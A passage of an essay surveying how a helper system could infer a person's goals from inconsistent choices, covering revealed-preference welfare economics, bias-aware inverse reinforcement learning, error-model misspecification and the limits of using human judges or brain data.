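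Suppose a man picks an apple over a banana, a banana over cherries, and cherries over an apple, but picks the apple when he can have any of the three. The apple is unambiguously better for him than the banana, and the banana than the cherries. The apple and the cherries are unranked, because he has chosen each when he could have had the other. No utility function fits his choices, but this ranking contains no cycle. Bernheim and Rangel prove that such a ranking never contains one, as long as the theory covers what he would choose from every finite set of options. If we didn't know what he picks from all three, the ranking would contain a cycle.

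They also prove that no other ranking can include more preferences without contradicting some of his choices. A helper could therefore assume as many preferences as his choices allow, which avoids the empty ranking, one that contradicts no choice but gives no basis for recommending anything.

The drawback of Bernheim and Rangel's approach is that none of the choices it relies on can be a mistake, because whatever a person picks from a set counts as one of the best options in it. To say that another option would have been better for that person, an economist has to exclude the choice from the evidence. Bernheim and Rangel therefore need rules about which choices count.

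Bernheim and Rangel's main rule is to exclude a choice if the person misunderstood her options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking left, although they know that the traffic comes from the right. Nobody infers that they want to be run over. In another example, a man picks one option when somebody describes both aloud, and the other when part of the description is in writing. If it turns out that the room was too dark to read in, we should trust his first choice. Bernheim and Rangel would use evidence from psychology and neuroscience to find failures of attention, memory or prediction. They call a choice a mistake if it involves such a failure and conflicts with choices that don't.

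This rule works well for Romeo, who didn't know that Juliet was alive. It doesn't settle the case of the novelist who keeps picking up her phone, because she may know exactly how much writing time she will lose and how much she will enjoy the chat.

Choices that change over time are harder still. Someone might choose fruit for next week's lunch and then switch to cake when the day comes. Her earlier choice may be wiser because she made it away from temptation, or her later one may be wiser because she couldn't appreciate the cake until then. Bernheim and Rangel argue that her choices can't settle this. Asking her which choice should count doesn't settle it either, because her answer is another choice, and if she gives it in advance, she is again away from temptation. We could ask whether that answer should count, but then we would have to ask the same about the next answer, "with no logical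 stopping point". Christiano's helper has the same problem, even though it can look up everything she would say.

An economist must also decide when two options are the same. If the time of choosing is part of the option, fruit chosen on Monday and fruit chosen on Friday are different options, so she never changed her mind. But including every detail would make her choices useless as evidence, as it did with utility functions over histories. Bernheim and Rangel suggest including only features that would stay the same if somebody else chose for her. A car's color would be included because it doesn't depend on who picks the car, while "chosen by her on Friday" would be left out because it no longer applies if an official chooses. They accept that other economists may include different features.

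Suppose a student would pay at most $16 for a keyboard after thinking of an irrelevant low number, and at most $56 after thinking of a high one. If all her choices count, buying the keyboard is unambiguously better for her at $10, and keeping the money is unambiguously better at $60. Between $16 and $56, the theory gives no verdict because her choice depends on the number. We could get a verdict by excluding the choices she makes after one of the numbers, but we have no reason to think those choices reveal what the keyboard is worth to her any less well than the others.

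Giving up utility functions changes little when people are nearly consistent. Bernheim and Rangel prove that as the inconsistencies in people's choices shrink, the ranking their method produces approaches the one an ordinary utility function would give.

### Is there a rational person underneath?

Many behavioural economists exclude choices more freely, by removing the effects of ignorance, inattention and weak self-control from people's preferences. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this approach treats people as perfectly rational agents trapped inside a psychological shell. Splitting a person into a reward function and a planner similarly treats the planner as a flawed shell around the person's aims.

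Their first example is an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler. Students who had just received a coffee mug would sell it for a median price of $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at only $3.12. Already owning the mug seems a poor reason to value it twice as highly. But we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low, so a helper trying to correct the error can't determine which figure to correct.

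Infante and colleagues then imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is nearer the front. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but none of his limitations, and knows exactly how each option would taste and affect his health. If these considerations don't determine which is better, SuperReasoner's ranking has a gap, and he still feels inclined to take whatever is at the front. Infante and colleagues can find no principle of sound reasoning that he would violate by doing so. If they are right, Joe's choice could depend on the display even if he reasoned perfectly, so the dependence isn't necessarily a mistake. We could insist that SuperReasoner complete his ranking, but he would have to do it arbitrarily, and we couldn't infer the result from anything about Joe.

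They make a similar point about Savage, who changed one of his Allais choices and said that he had corrected an error. He decided which one to change by considering a simpler choice, between $500,000 for certain and ten chances in eleven of $2.5 million, and he trusted his inclination there more than his inclinations in the two Allais choices. This is a sensible way to decide, but somebody else might trust a different inclination and resolve the conflict the other way.

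Some psychologists contrast a fast, automatic side of the mind with a slow, reflective side. Infante and colleagues argue against treating the reflective side as the rational agent, because reflection evolved later and mostly supports the automatic processes when they run into difficulty. There is no reason to expect the reflective side to have a complete set of preferences of its own.

*On the Econ within* (Hausman, 2016) divides the critique into three claims: that corrected preferences have no psychological basis, that we have little evidence about them, and that policies should make it easier for people to choose instead of trying to satisfy those preferences. Hausman questions all three. Separating them helps because a preference can exist even if we have little evidence about it. The cafeteria argument shows only that some choices have no correct version, since it relies on Joe having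 no ranking between cake and fruit. But we can say, without assuming an inner rational agent, that Romeo would have preferred to elope if he had known Juliet was alive. Infante and colleagues themselves accept that people make a mistake when confusing tariffs lead them to overpay for identical electricity.

A helper watching Joe therefore has to work out where his preferences have gaps as well as where he makes mistakes, and the same evidence can support either explanation. He may have no preference between cake and fruit, or he may prefer fruit but get distracted by the cake at the front. The display harms him only if he prefers fruit, and moving the fruit to the front would then help him.

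### Building values instead of finding them

If Joe has no hidden preference between cake and fruit, a helper that fails to find one has missed nothing. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a helper's failure by how far it falls short of the person's true reward function, but that measure doesn't apply where there is no true answer. Parents naming a baby need a good way to decide, and several names might be fine. They don't usually study their past behaviour to find out which name they have always wanted. On this view, people build many of their values as they go, and a helper should take part in that process in a way people can trust. Steiner's proposal for machines that learn human values is similar.

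Infante and colleagues offer economists a modest version of the idea, which they call regularisation. An economist studying unemployment across a country may need one home address for each job seeker. If someone has two homes, she picks one because her model requires a single address, not because she has found out where he really lives. Similarly, a doctor might turn a patient's inconsistent answers into a utility function to choose a treatment, without claiming that the patient had that function all along.

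I find this persuasive for choices like Joe's and for the choice between law and the clarinet. It also explains why more data wouldn't help. But the doctor can tidy the answers in more than one way, and the choice may affect which treatment the patient gets. Someone still has to explain what makes one way of settling a person's values better than another.

An obvious answer is to leave the choice to the person, which works when the helper can avoid influencing it. Sugden has proposed judging policies by the opportunities they give people, regardless of the preferences behind their choices, and a reader of Christiano's essay suggested that a helper should protect a person's agency when her preferences are unclear. But the manager of Joe's cafeteria can't avoid influencing what people choose, because some food has to go at the front. Extra options may not help either. Bernheim and Rangel describe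 a shopper who picks strawberry jam over any other single flavour but buys nothing when offered thirty.

Perhaps a good process is one that the person approves of. If approval afterwards is enough, Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories counts as a good process, because he is satisfied with the result. Asking beforehand prevents this, but the person may not understand what they are agreeing to, and their agreement, like other choices, can depend on how the question is worded.

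Another test is whether the process would have led her to a different decision if some irrelevant detail had changed. If a helper can turn her into a lawyer or a musician by changing the order of its questions, the helper has made the decision for her. But when her preferences really don't settle the choice, any process that reaches a decision has to base it on something else, and even a fair coin would fail this test. A process can also pass the test by pressing everyone towards the same answer.

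Truthfulness looks more promising. A helper that is forbidden to deceive people can tell Romeo that Juliet is alive but can't give Bob false theories, and we can check whether its statements are true without knowing anything about people's values. But a helper can still steer people with true statements. For example, patients respond differently to a treatment's survival rate than to its death rate, even though both give the same information.

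Each of these standards assumes something about which influences on a person are legitimate, much as an error model assumes which of her choices are mistakes. We can't infer which influences are legitimate from her behaviour. If she changes her mind after a long conversation, the change doesn't show whether the arguments convinced her or wore her down. So the difficulty remains when the aim is to build values, but it may become easier to manage, because a few public rules about influence could apply to everyone, while an error model has to describe one person's flaws in detail. For example, people who disagree about whether Joe should eat the cake can still agree that nobody should lie to him about what is in it.

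## What added assumptions make goal inference possible, and how well do they work?

Suppose hospital records show that doctors give Treatment B to 75% of patients with an illness and Treatment A to the rest. B may be the better treatment for all of them, in which case a quarter of the decisions are mistakes. Or A may be better for the quarter of patients who have low blood pressure, in which case the doctors may be right every time, but nobody recorded blood pressure. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show that the same records can fit both explanations. Which one people choose depends on whether they trust the record-keeping or the doctors more.

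Benac and colleagues trust the doctors and calculate the smallest amount of missing information that would make the doctors' decisions look right. They need the smallest amount because unlimited missing information could contain the whole list of treatments, and any decision would then count as right, as with the 1-and-0 function.

Observing the man who smokes only with friends can't show whether he wants to smoke, because the competing explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation. Unlike the hospital case, which a blood pressure measurement could settle, this one requires a normative assumption about which of his choices reflect what he wants. If a helper assumes that his choices when alone show what he wants everywhere, it will conclude that he wants to abstain and that smoking with friends is a mistake. If it relies on his choices in company instead, it will conclude that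 he wants to smoke and that abstaining alone is the mistake.

### Listing the biases in advance

One approach is to specify the mistakes people are likely to make, then look for aims that would explain their behaviour given those mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. In one of its examples, Alice walks towards a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Another branch of the doughnut shop was closer to where she started, so her route makes little sense if she wanted doughnuts all along. Her stop also makes little sense if she wanted the café and stuck to her plan.

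Her route does make sense if she is naive about her own impatience. Suppose a doughnut is worth 10 to her and a reward *d* steps away has the hyperbolic weight 1/(1 + *d*). The nearer doughnut shop is 3 steps from her starting point, the café is 7 steps away, and the second doughnut shop is 2 steps before the café. If the café is worth V, she sets out for it when

V/8 > 10/4, so V > 20

and gives in at the second doughnut shop when

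10 > V/3, so V < 30

She therefore prefers the café, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts once she is next to them. A helper that assumed she made only random errors would have to treat part of her walk as noise.

Evans and colleagues compared their model's inferences with people's. In one experiment, 120 people rated explanations of routes like this one after seeing the same person go to the café twice. They rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation. But other participants, who had no such history and wrote their own explanations, more often mentioned false beliefs or ordinary preferences, such as Alice not knowing about the nearer shop or liking the second one better.

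In a third experiment, 50 people saw someone choose doughnuts twice and the café once. The model gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, and 54% of the participants agreed. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts. The 95% confidence interval for the participants' answers runs from 47% to 61%, which includes an even split, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The model's 59% also depends on its prior assumption about noise.

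A person's goals can be easier to infer if she has a known bias than if she is perfectly rational. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) consider someone choosing a path near a hole with rewards on either side. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so her route doesn't reveal which one she prefers, while an optimist heads for the larger reward despite the risk.

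The method can go badly wrong if the true bias isn't on the list. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A helper that accounts only for hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete her draft so that she can write it again.

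### Learning the biases from behaviour

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid the list by training a neural network to learn how an agent plans. To rule out arbitrary answers, they assumed that an agent plans in the same way in similar situations. They also assumed either that its planning is close to optimal or that the researchers already know what it wants in some situations.

Shah and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents in small grids where a few squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents were optimal. Others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, or inconsistent over time, and each kind also had a version that made random errors. They inferred the rewards from an agent's movements, worked out the best plan for those rewards, and measured how much of the true reward the plan would earn.

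| Assumption about the agent | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| It is optimal | 67% |
| It makes Boltzmann errors | 80% |
| It plans the same way in every grid, and its rewards are known in 7,000 of 8,000 grids | 90% |
| It plans the same way in every grid, and is close to optimal | 86% |
| It plans the same way in every grid | 3% |

The last two rows use the same network. For the 86% result, Shah and colleagues first trained it to imitate optimal agents and then let it adjust to the agent being observed. Skipping the first stage cut the result to 3% but improved the network's predictions of the agents' movements. It predicted 72% of the optimal agent's movements in new grids, compared with 64% when the first stage was included. This supports Christiano's point that a more accurate model of behaviour isn't necessarily a better guide to what somebody wants.

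Using a neural network also reduced the amount of reward recovered. When the agent really was optimal, an exact planning method recovered 98% of the reward, while the learned planners recovered about 87%. Better networks might reduce that loss. Calculating these percentages required knowing the agents' true rewards, which Shah and colleagues had chosen themselves, so the test will be harder to repeat with people.

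### Assuming that people plan with limited effort

Researchers can assume that many mistakes happen because thinking takes effort, instead of listing biases one by one. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) assume that people spend a limited time searching for a plan, follow the most promising partial plan they have found, and plan again when it runs out.

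One test of goal inference that assumes limited planning used a game where a player collects keys to open doors and reach one of three gems. In one case, a player uses her only key on a door that brings her closer to the blue gem, then finds that a second door blocks her way to it. A helper that expects competent planning might conclude that she never wanted the blue gem, but the limited-planning model infers that she wanted it and didn't look far enough ahead.

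Eight people watched ten games and judged which gem the player wanted as each game went on. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with the model's and at 0.51 with those of a method that assumed Boltzmann errors. The Boltzmann method did badly when players turned back, because it treats undoing an earlier move as a fairly likely random error. The human judges took turning back as a sign that the player had been after something else.

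The model also did fairly well with real players. Three quarters of the way through each game, it gave the highest probability to the right goal 79% of the time in the game with gems, compared with 33% for guessing. In a game where players built one of five words out of blocks, it did so 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But only five people supplied these games, and the model had a short list of possible goals, which an observer would rarely have for a decision like choosing a career.

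Another way to save effort is to ignore things. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, assume that a driver pays attention to some of the objects around her and plans as if the others weren't there. Each object she attends to has a small cost, and she may also have a habit of noticing or ignoring objects of a certain kind. Suppose that noticing a patch of ice improves her drive by 5 points and costs 1 point of effort. The net benefit is 4, and under the model's formula she notices the ice with probability

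e⁴/(e⁴ + 1) ≈ 98%

If she grew up somewhere warm and has a bias of −10 against noticing ice, the net benefit becomes −6 and the probability falls to about 0.2%.

A helper that assumes a driver is paying full attention will try to explain why she drives over ice by supposing that she likes it. Banerjee and colleagues tested this approach on a simulated driver who tended to ignore ice. Even when the standard method could add a reward for driving on ice, vary the amount of random error, and change how much the driver discounted the future, it fitted her behavior badly. The simulated driver crossed two patches of ice about equally often, but the fitted version crossed the first patch and mostly avoided the second.

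The attention model recovered most of the simulated drivers' biases accurately. It did less well with a bias against noticing parked cars, because the penalty for hitting one is so large that drivers attend to them anyway. Banerjee and colleagues gave the model the drivers' goals, so it had to infer only their mistakes, and they did not test it on human drivers. The results show that a reward function can be a poor explanation of inattention, but they don't show that the method can distinguish inattention from unusual goals.

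In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) assumed that each person has one reward function but looks further ahead in some situations than in others. They used data from 52 people who crossed a simulated road and 47 who overtook cars on a simulated highway. The table gives the share of actions that each method predicted correctly in new episodes.

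| Method | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, with no limit on foresight | 55% | 63% |
| Foresight that depends on the situation | 65% | 72% |
| Plain imitation, with no reward function | 69% | 79% |

More realistic planning improved the predictions, but the best predictions came from a method that learned nothing about what people wanted. Changing the planner had little effect on the inferred aims. On the highway, the rewards from the two reward-learning methods correlated at 0.86, about as strongly as the rewards from two runs of a single method.

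Kim and colleagues sorted the road-crossing data into ten kinds of situation. The learned rewards favoured stepping forward over standing still in all ten, but in six of them people stood still more often. People may have been too cautious, or the rewards may have left out how much they disliked the risk. A helper can't use higher prediction accuracy to determine which explanation is right.

### People who are still finding out what they like

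All these methods treat the person's planning as fixed, but somebody who has just taken up jazz may try many kinds before she knows which she likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* gives a simple rule for helping a person whose mistakes become less serious with practice: recommend whatever she chose last. The helper repeats her early mistakes until she stops making them, so if the rewards she has missed so far add up to at most *f*, the helper's missed rewards add up to at most *f* + 1.

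To estimate how much she prefers her favourite, the helper can assume that her choices come to follow the Boltzmann formula, and look for the rewards that would produce the frequencies it has observed. Suppose she prefers modern jazz to swing by 1, and β is 1, so that she will eventually choose modern jazz 73% of the time. At first, though, she picks at random for 20 albums. After 100 albums, modern jazz makes up about 68% of her choices, and the helper estimates her preference as

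ln(0.68/0.32) ≈ 0.8

After 1,000 albums, the estimate is about 0.98, because the random choices matter less. The paper proves that such estimates improve over time if she learns quickly enough. It doesn't test the method on people, and it assumes she has a fixed taste to discover. That assumption fails if listening to modern jazz makes her like it, in which case her early choices were not mistakes.

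### What a wrong error model costs

None of these error models is exactly right, so it matters how much a small error in one of them changes the inferred goals. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a helper that has unlimited data but is wrong about how a person turns rewards into behaviour. They ask when the helper will still infer a reward function that has the same best policy as hers, or one that ranks all policies as hers does.

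If the helper assumes that she always acts optimally, it can infer her goals wrongly whenever she doesn't. With the Boltzmann model, it still identifies the best policy if she takes each action some of the time and the best one most often. It ranks all policies correctly only if its sole mistake is about β, which measures how careful she is.

The Boltzmann model can handle frequent mistakes that vary in direction, but not the hardest cases, in which a mistake has become someone's usual choice. The novelist who picks up her phone every ten minutes may usually make the wrong choice, and the smoker may do the same when he is with friends.

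Skalse and Abate also prove that none of the standard models is safe if the helper is wrong about how much the person discounts the future, or about what she thinks her actions will lead to. To see how a wrong discount rate can mislead, suppose a woman chooses between coffee today, worth 3 to her, and lunch tomorrow, worth 4. She halves the value of anything a day away, so lunch counts as 2 and she takes the coffee 73% of the time. A helper that knows what coffee is worth to her but uses a discount factor of 0.9 will solve

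3 − 0.9 × R(lunch) = 1

and conclude that lunch is worth about 2.2. If both are on offer today, it will bring her coffee when she would rather have lunch.

By their strict standard, a helper fails if it gets even one comparison between policies wrong. They expect a nearly correct discount rate to give nearly correct results, but have not resolved that case.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, measure the size of the error instead. They describe a reward function by a list of numbers, θ, such as the weights on safety and speed. They first prove that when actions can vary continuously, a model of a person's errors can be almost exactly right in every situation and still lead to a very wrong θ. The proof uses a hypothetical person who behaves unusually only at the exact actions the helper observes, which is unlikely in practice.

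They then prove a more encouraging result for people whose behaviour changes smoothly with their aims. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never lead her to choose vanilla. The technical condition, strong log-concavity, has a constant *c* that measures how sharply her behaviour distinguishes between possible aims. If both she and the helper's model of her meet the condition, then

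average squared error in θ ≤ (2/*c*) × D

where D measures how far the model's predictions are from her actual behaviour and is 0 when they match. With *c* = 2 and D = 0.04, the average squared error is at most 0.04, so a typical error is 0.2 or less. Reducing D to 0.01 brings that down to 0.1.

The guarantee has three limits. Some simple navigation problems violate the smoothness condition. A small error in θ can still lead to poor results in a new environment that magnifies it. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data and the correct error model would determine a single θ, which sets aside the ambiguity that makes goal inference hard.

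The bound can also be too loose to be useful. For short-sighted people, Hong and colleagues give a formula for how large D could be. With three actions, rewards no larger than 1, and discount factors of 0.9 in the model and 0.8 in reality, the formula allows D to be as high as 30.

Their experiments were more encouraging than the bound. Ten people played a game in which they had to land a spacecraft on a pad. They often misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so a helper that expected skilled play could mistake where they were trying to land. The estimate of the pad's position steadily improved as the researchers made the error model more like the players. But θ, the pad's position, was a single number, and the researchers knew its true value. A helper can correct people's landings using an error model built from their behaviour on known goals, but nobody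 has comparable records of novelists or city planners pursuing goals that are known for certain.

### From one value to another

Even a helper that interprets every observed choice correctly can infer little about what the person would want in situations they have never faced. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, adds the assumption that people value many things for what they expect those things to lead to. For example, he is confident that a stranger would not want a scorpion in the stranger's bedroom, although he has never seen the stranger near one. He infers this from other things the stranger probably values, such as health.

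He turns this into a formula. The value of an outcome is whatever it is worth in itself plus the difference that the person expects it to make to other things she values. Suppose Miriam rates having flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes that a vaccine would reduce her risk from 20% to 8%. If the vaccine is worth nothing to her in itself, its value is

(0.08 × −100) − (0.20 × −100) = 12

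A helper can therefore predict that she will want the vaccine even if it has never seen her near a clinic. It can also infer from a clinic visit that she wants to avoid flu. A helper that only recorded a reward for being vaccinated might offer her the same injection every week.

Inferring a person's goals from her basic values would be very useful for new technologies and disasters, where a helper has no past choices to learn from. But the helper must already know something about her, and her actions can be ambiguous. A visit to a clinic, for example, is also consistent with wanting to please her employer. The helper needs to know her beliefs as well as her basic values, and people don't always follow their values through to their consequences.

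De Font-Reaulx leaves open what the helper should do when a value rests on a false belief. If a man values smoking only because he thinks it is harmless, the formula gives smoking one value based on his beliefs and another based on the facts, and somebody still has to decide which to act on. The helper could tell him the facts, but that won't work if he refuses to listen or has to decide before he can take them in.

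### Asking people and combining their answers

A helper could also ask people what they want. This works well for ordinary requests, and it can quickly show which explanation is right when a long record of choices leaves several open. The helper might learn from one question that Alice didn't know about a nearer doughnut shop. But it still has to make assumptions about which answers express a person's aims and which come from politeness, embarrassment or the wording of the question.

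In 2019 Armstrong set out a research programme that makes this kind of assumption explicit. It starts from what he calls partial preferences, the comparisons people make in their own mental models while holding most other things fixed. For example, a woman might imagine forgetting a friend's birthday and judge that worse than remembering it. Armstrong proposes to count such judgements as real preferences, even if she often forgets birthdays. He would then combine her preferences into a utility function, giving more weight to stronger ones and using her views about her own preferences to settle some conflicts between them.

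This assumption rules out many absurd explanations. A person who winces at the thought of forgetting a birthday doesn't want to forget it, even if someone could invent a planner that makes that goal fit her behaviour. The assumption also allows for weakness of will, because her judgement counts even when she acts against it.

Combining the judgements is harder. The would-be lawyer has no settled view about how much salary to give up for creativity, but Armstrong aims to construct a single utility function, which requires weighting one against the other. If her views about her own preferences don't determine the weights, the designer has to choose them, and a different designer could choose weights that favour a different career. Armstrong accepts that the process will involve some arbitrary choices and hopes for a result that is good enough rather than uniquely correct.

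### Would it help to look inside the brain?

Partial preferences exist in people's heads, so a detailed picture of the brain could settle some factual questions that a helper would otherwise have to guess at. If a scan could reveal that Romeo believes Juliet is dead, a helper would no longer have to wonder whether he wants to die for some other reason. Researchers could also use brain recordings to test whether people plan the way an error model assumes. Kim and colleagues suggest comparing their estimates of foresight with activity in brain regions involved in planning, and checking whether the estimates change when people are under time pressure.

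But the scan still doesn't show which parts of a brain carry a person's wishes and which carry habits or compulsions. Suppose that each time the novelist reaches for her phone, the scan detects a burst of activity in one circuit, followed by a weaker signal in another. The first circuit might carry her wish to talk to friends and the second a guilty habit left over from school, or the first might carry a compulsion and the second her wish to finish the book.

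Researchers could label the circuits by finding which ones are active when people say they want something. This assumes that what people say is a reliable guide to what they want, as a helper also assumes when it asks them. Researchers could instead label a circuit by what it evolved to do, but Christiano's worry about reproductive success applies to that rule. Access to the brain could make a normative assumption much easier to apply, since it would reveal when somebody is tired, distracted or misinformed. Researchers would still have to decide that choices made in those states count for less.

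### Agreeing with human judges

Researchers often check inferred goals against human judgement, as Evans and colleagues did with 50 people and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues did with eight. Language models might make this possible on a much larger scale. They learn from novels, biographies and advice columns, in which people constantly explain what others wanted and where they went wrong. This text contains many of the shared assumptions that, according to Armstrong and Mindermann, make it easy for people to understand one another. A language model may therefore be able to give the ordinary interpretation of the smoker or of Alice's walk without anyone writing the assumptions down. The experiments above tested other kinds of model, so they don't show how reliably language models do this.

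Such a model would be a far more sensible helper than one that took every choice at face value, and most requests for help need nothing more. But Christiano asked how a machine could do better than the person it is helping, and agreement with human judges doesn't answer that question. If the judges share a mistake, a method scores higher for making it too. Judges can also disagree. When 54% of people thought that someone preferred the café, a method that matched the average would still contradict many of them.

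The experiments with games show that a model can match people's judgements about a player's goal more closely than another model does, yet identify the actual goal less accurately. Three quarters of the way through the games in their main comparison, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' limited-planning model named the right goal less often than a Boltzmann method in all four kinds of game, even though its judgements had been much closer to people's in the game with gems. The comparison somewhat favoured the Boltzmann method, which could concentrate its calculations on the positions that players were going to reach. No real helper could know those positions in advance. The researchers could compare the methods' accuracy only because they knew each player's goal.

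There is no such record to check against for the man who gives to charity mostly when his friends are watching. A language model could correctly predict that 70% of people would say he cares about his reputation and not about the poor. To infer what he cares about, a helper would still have to determine whether the majority is right.
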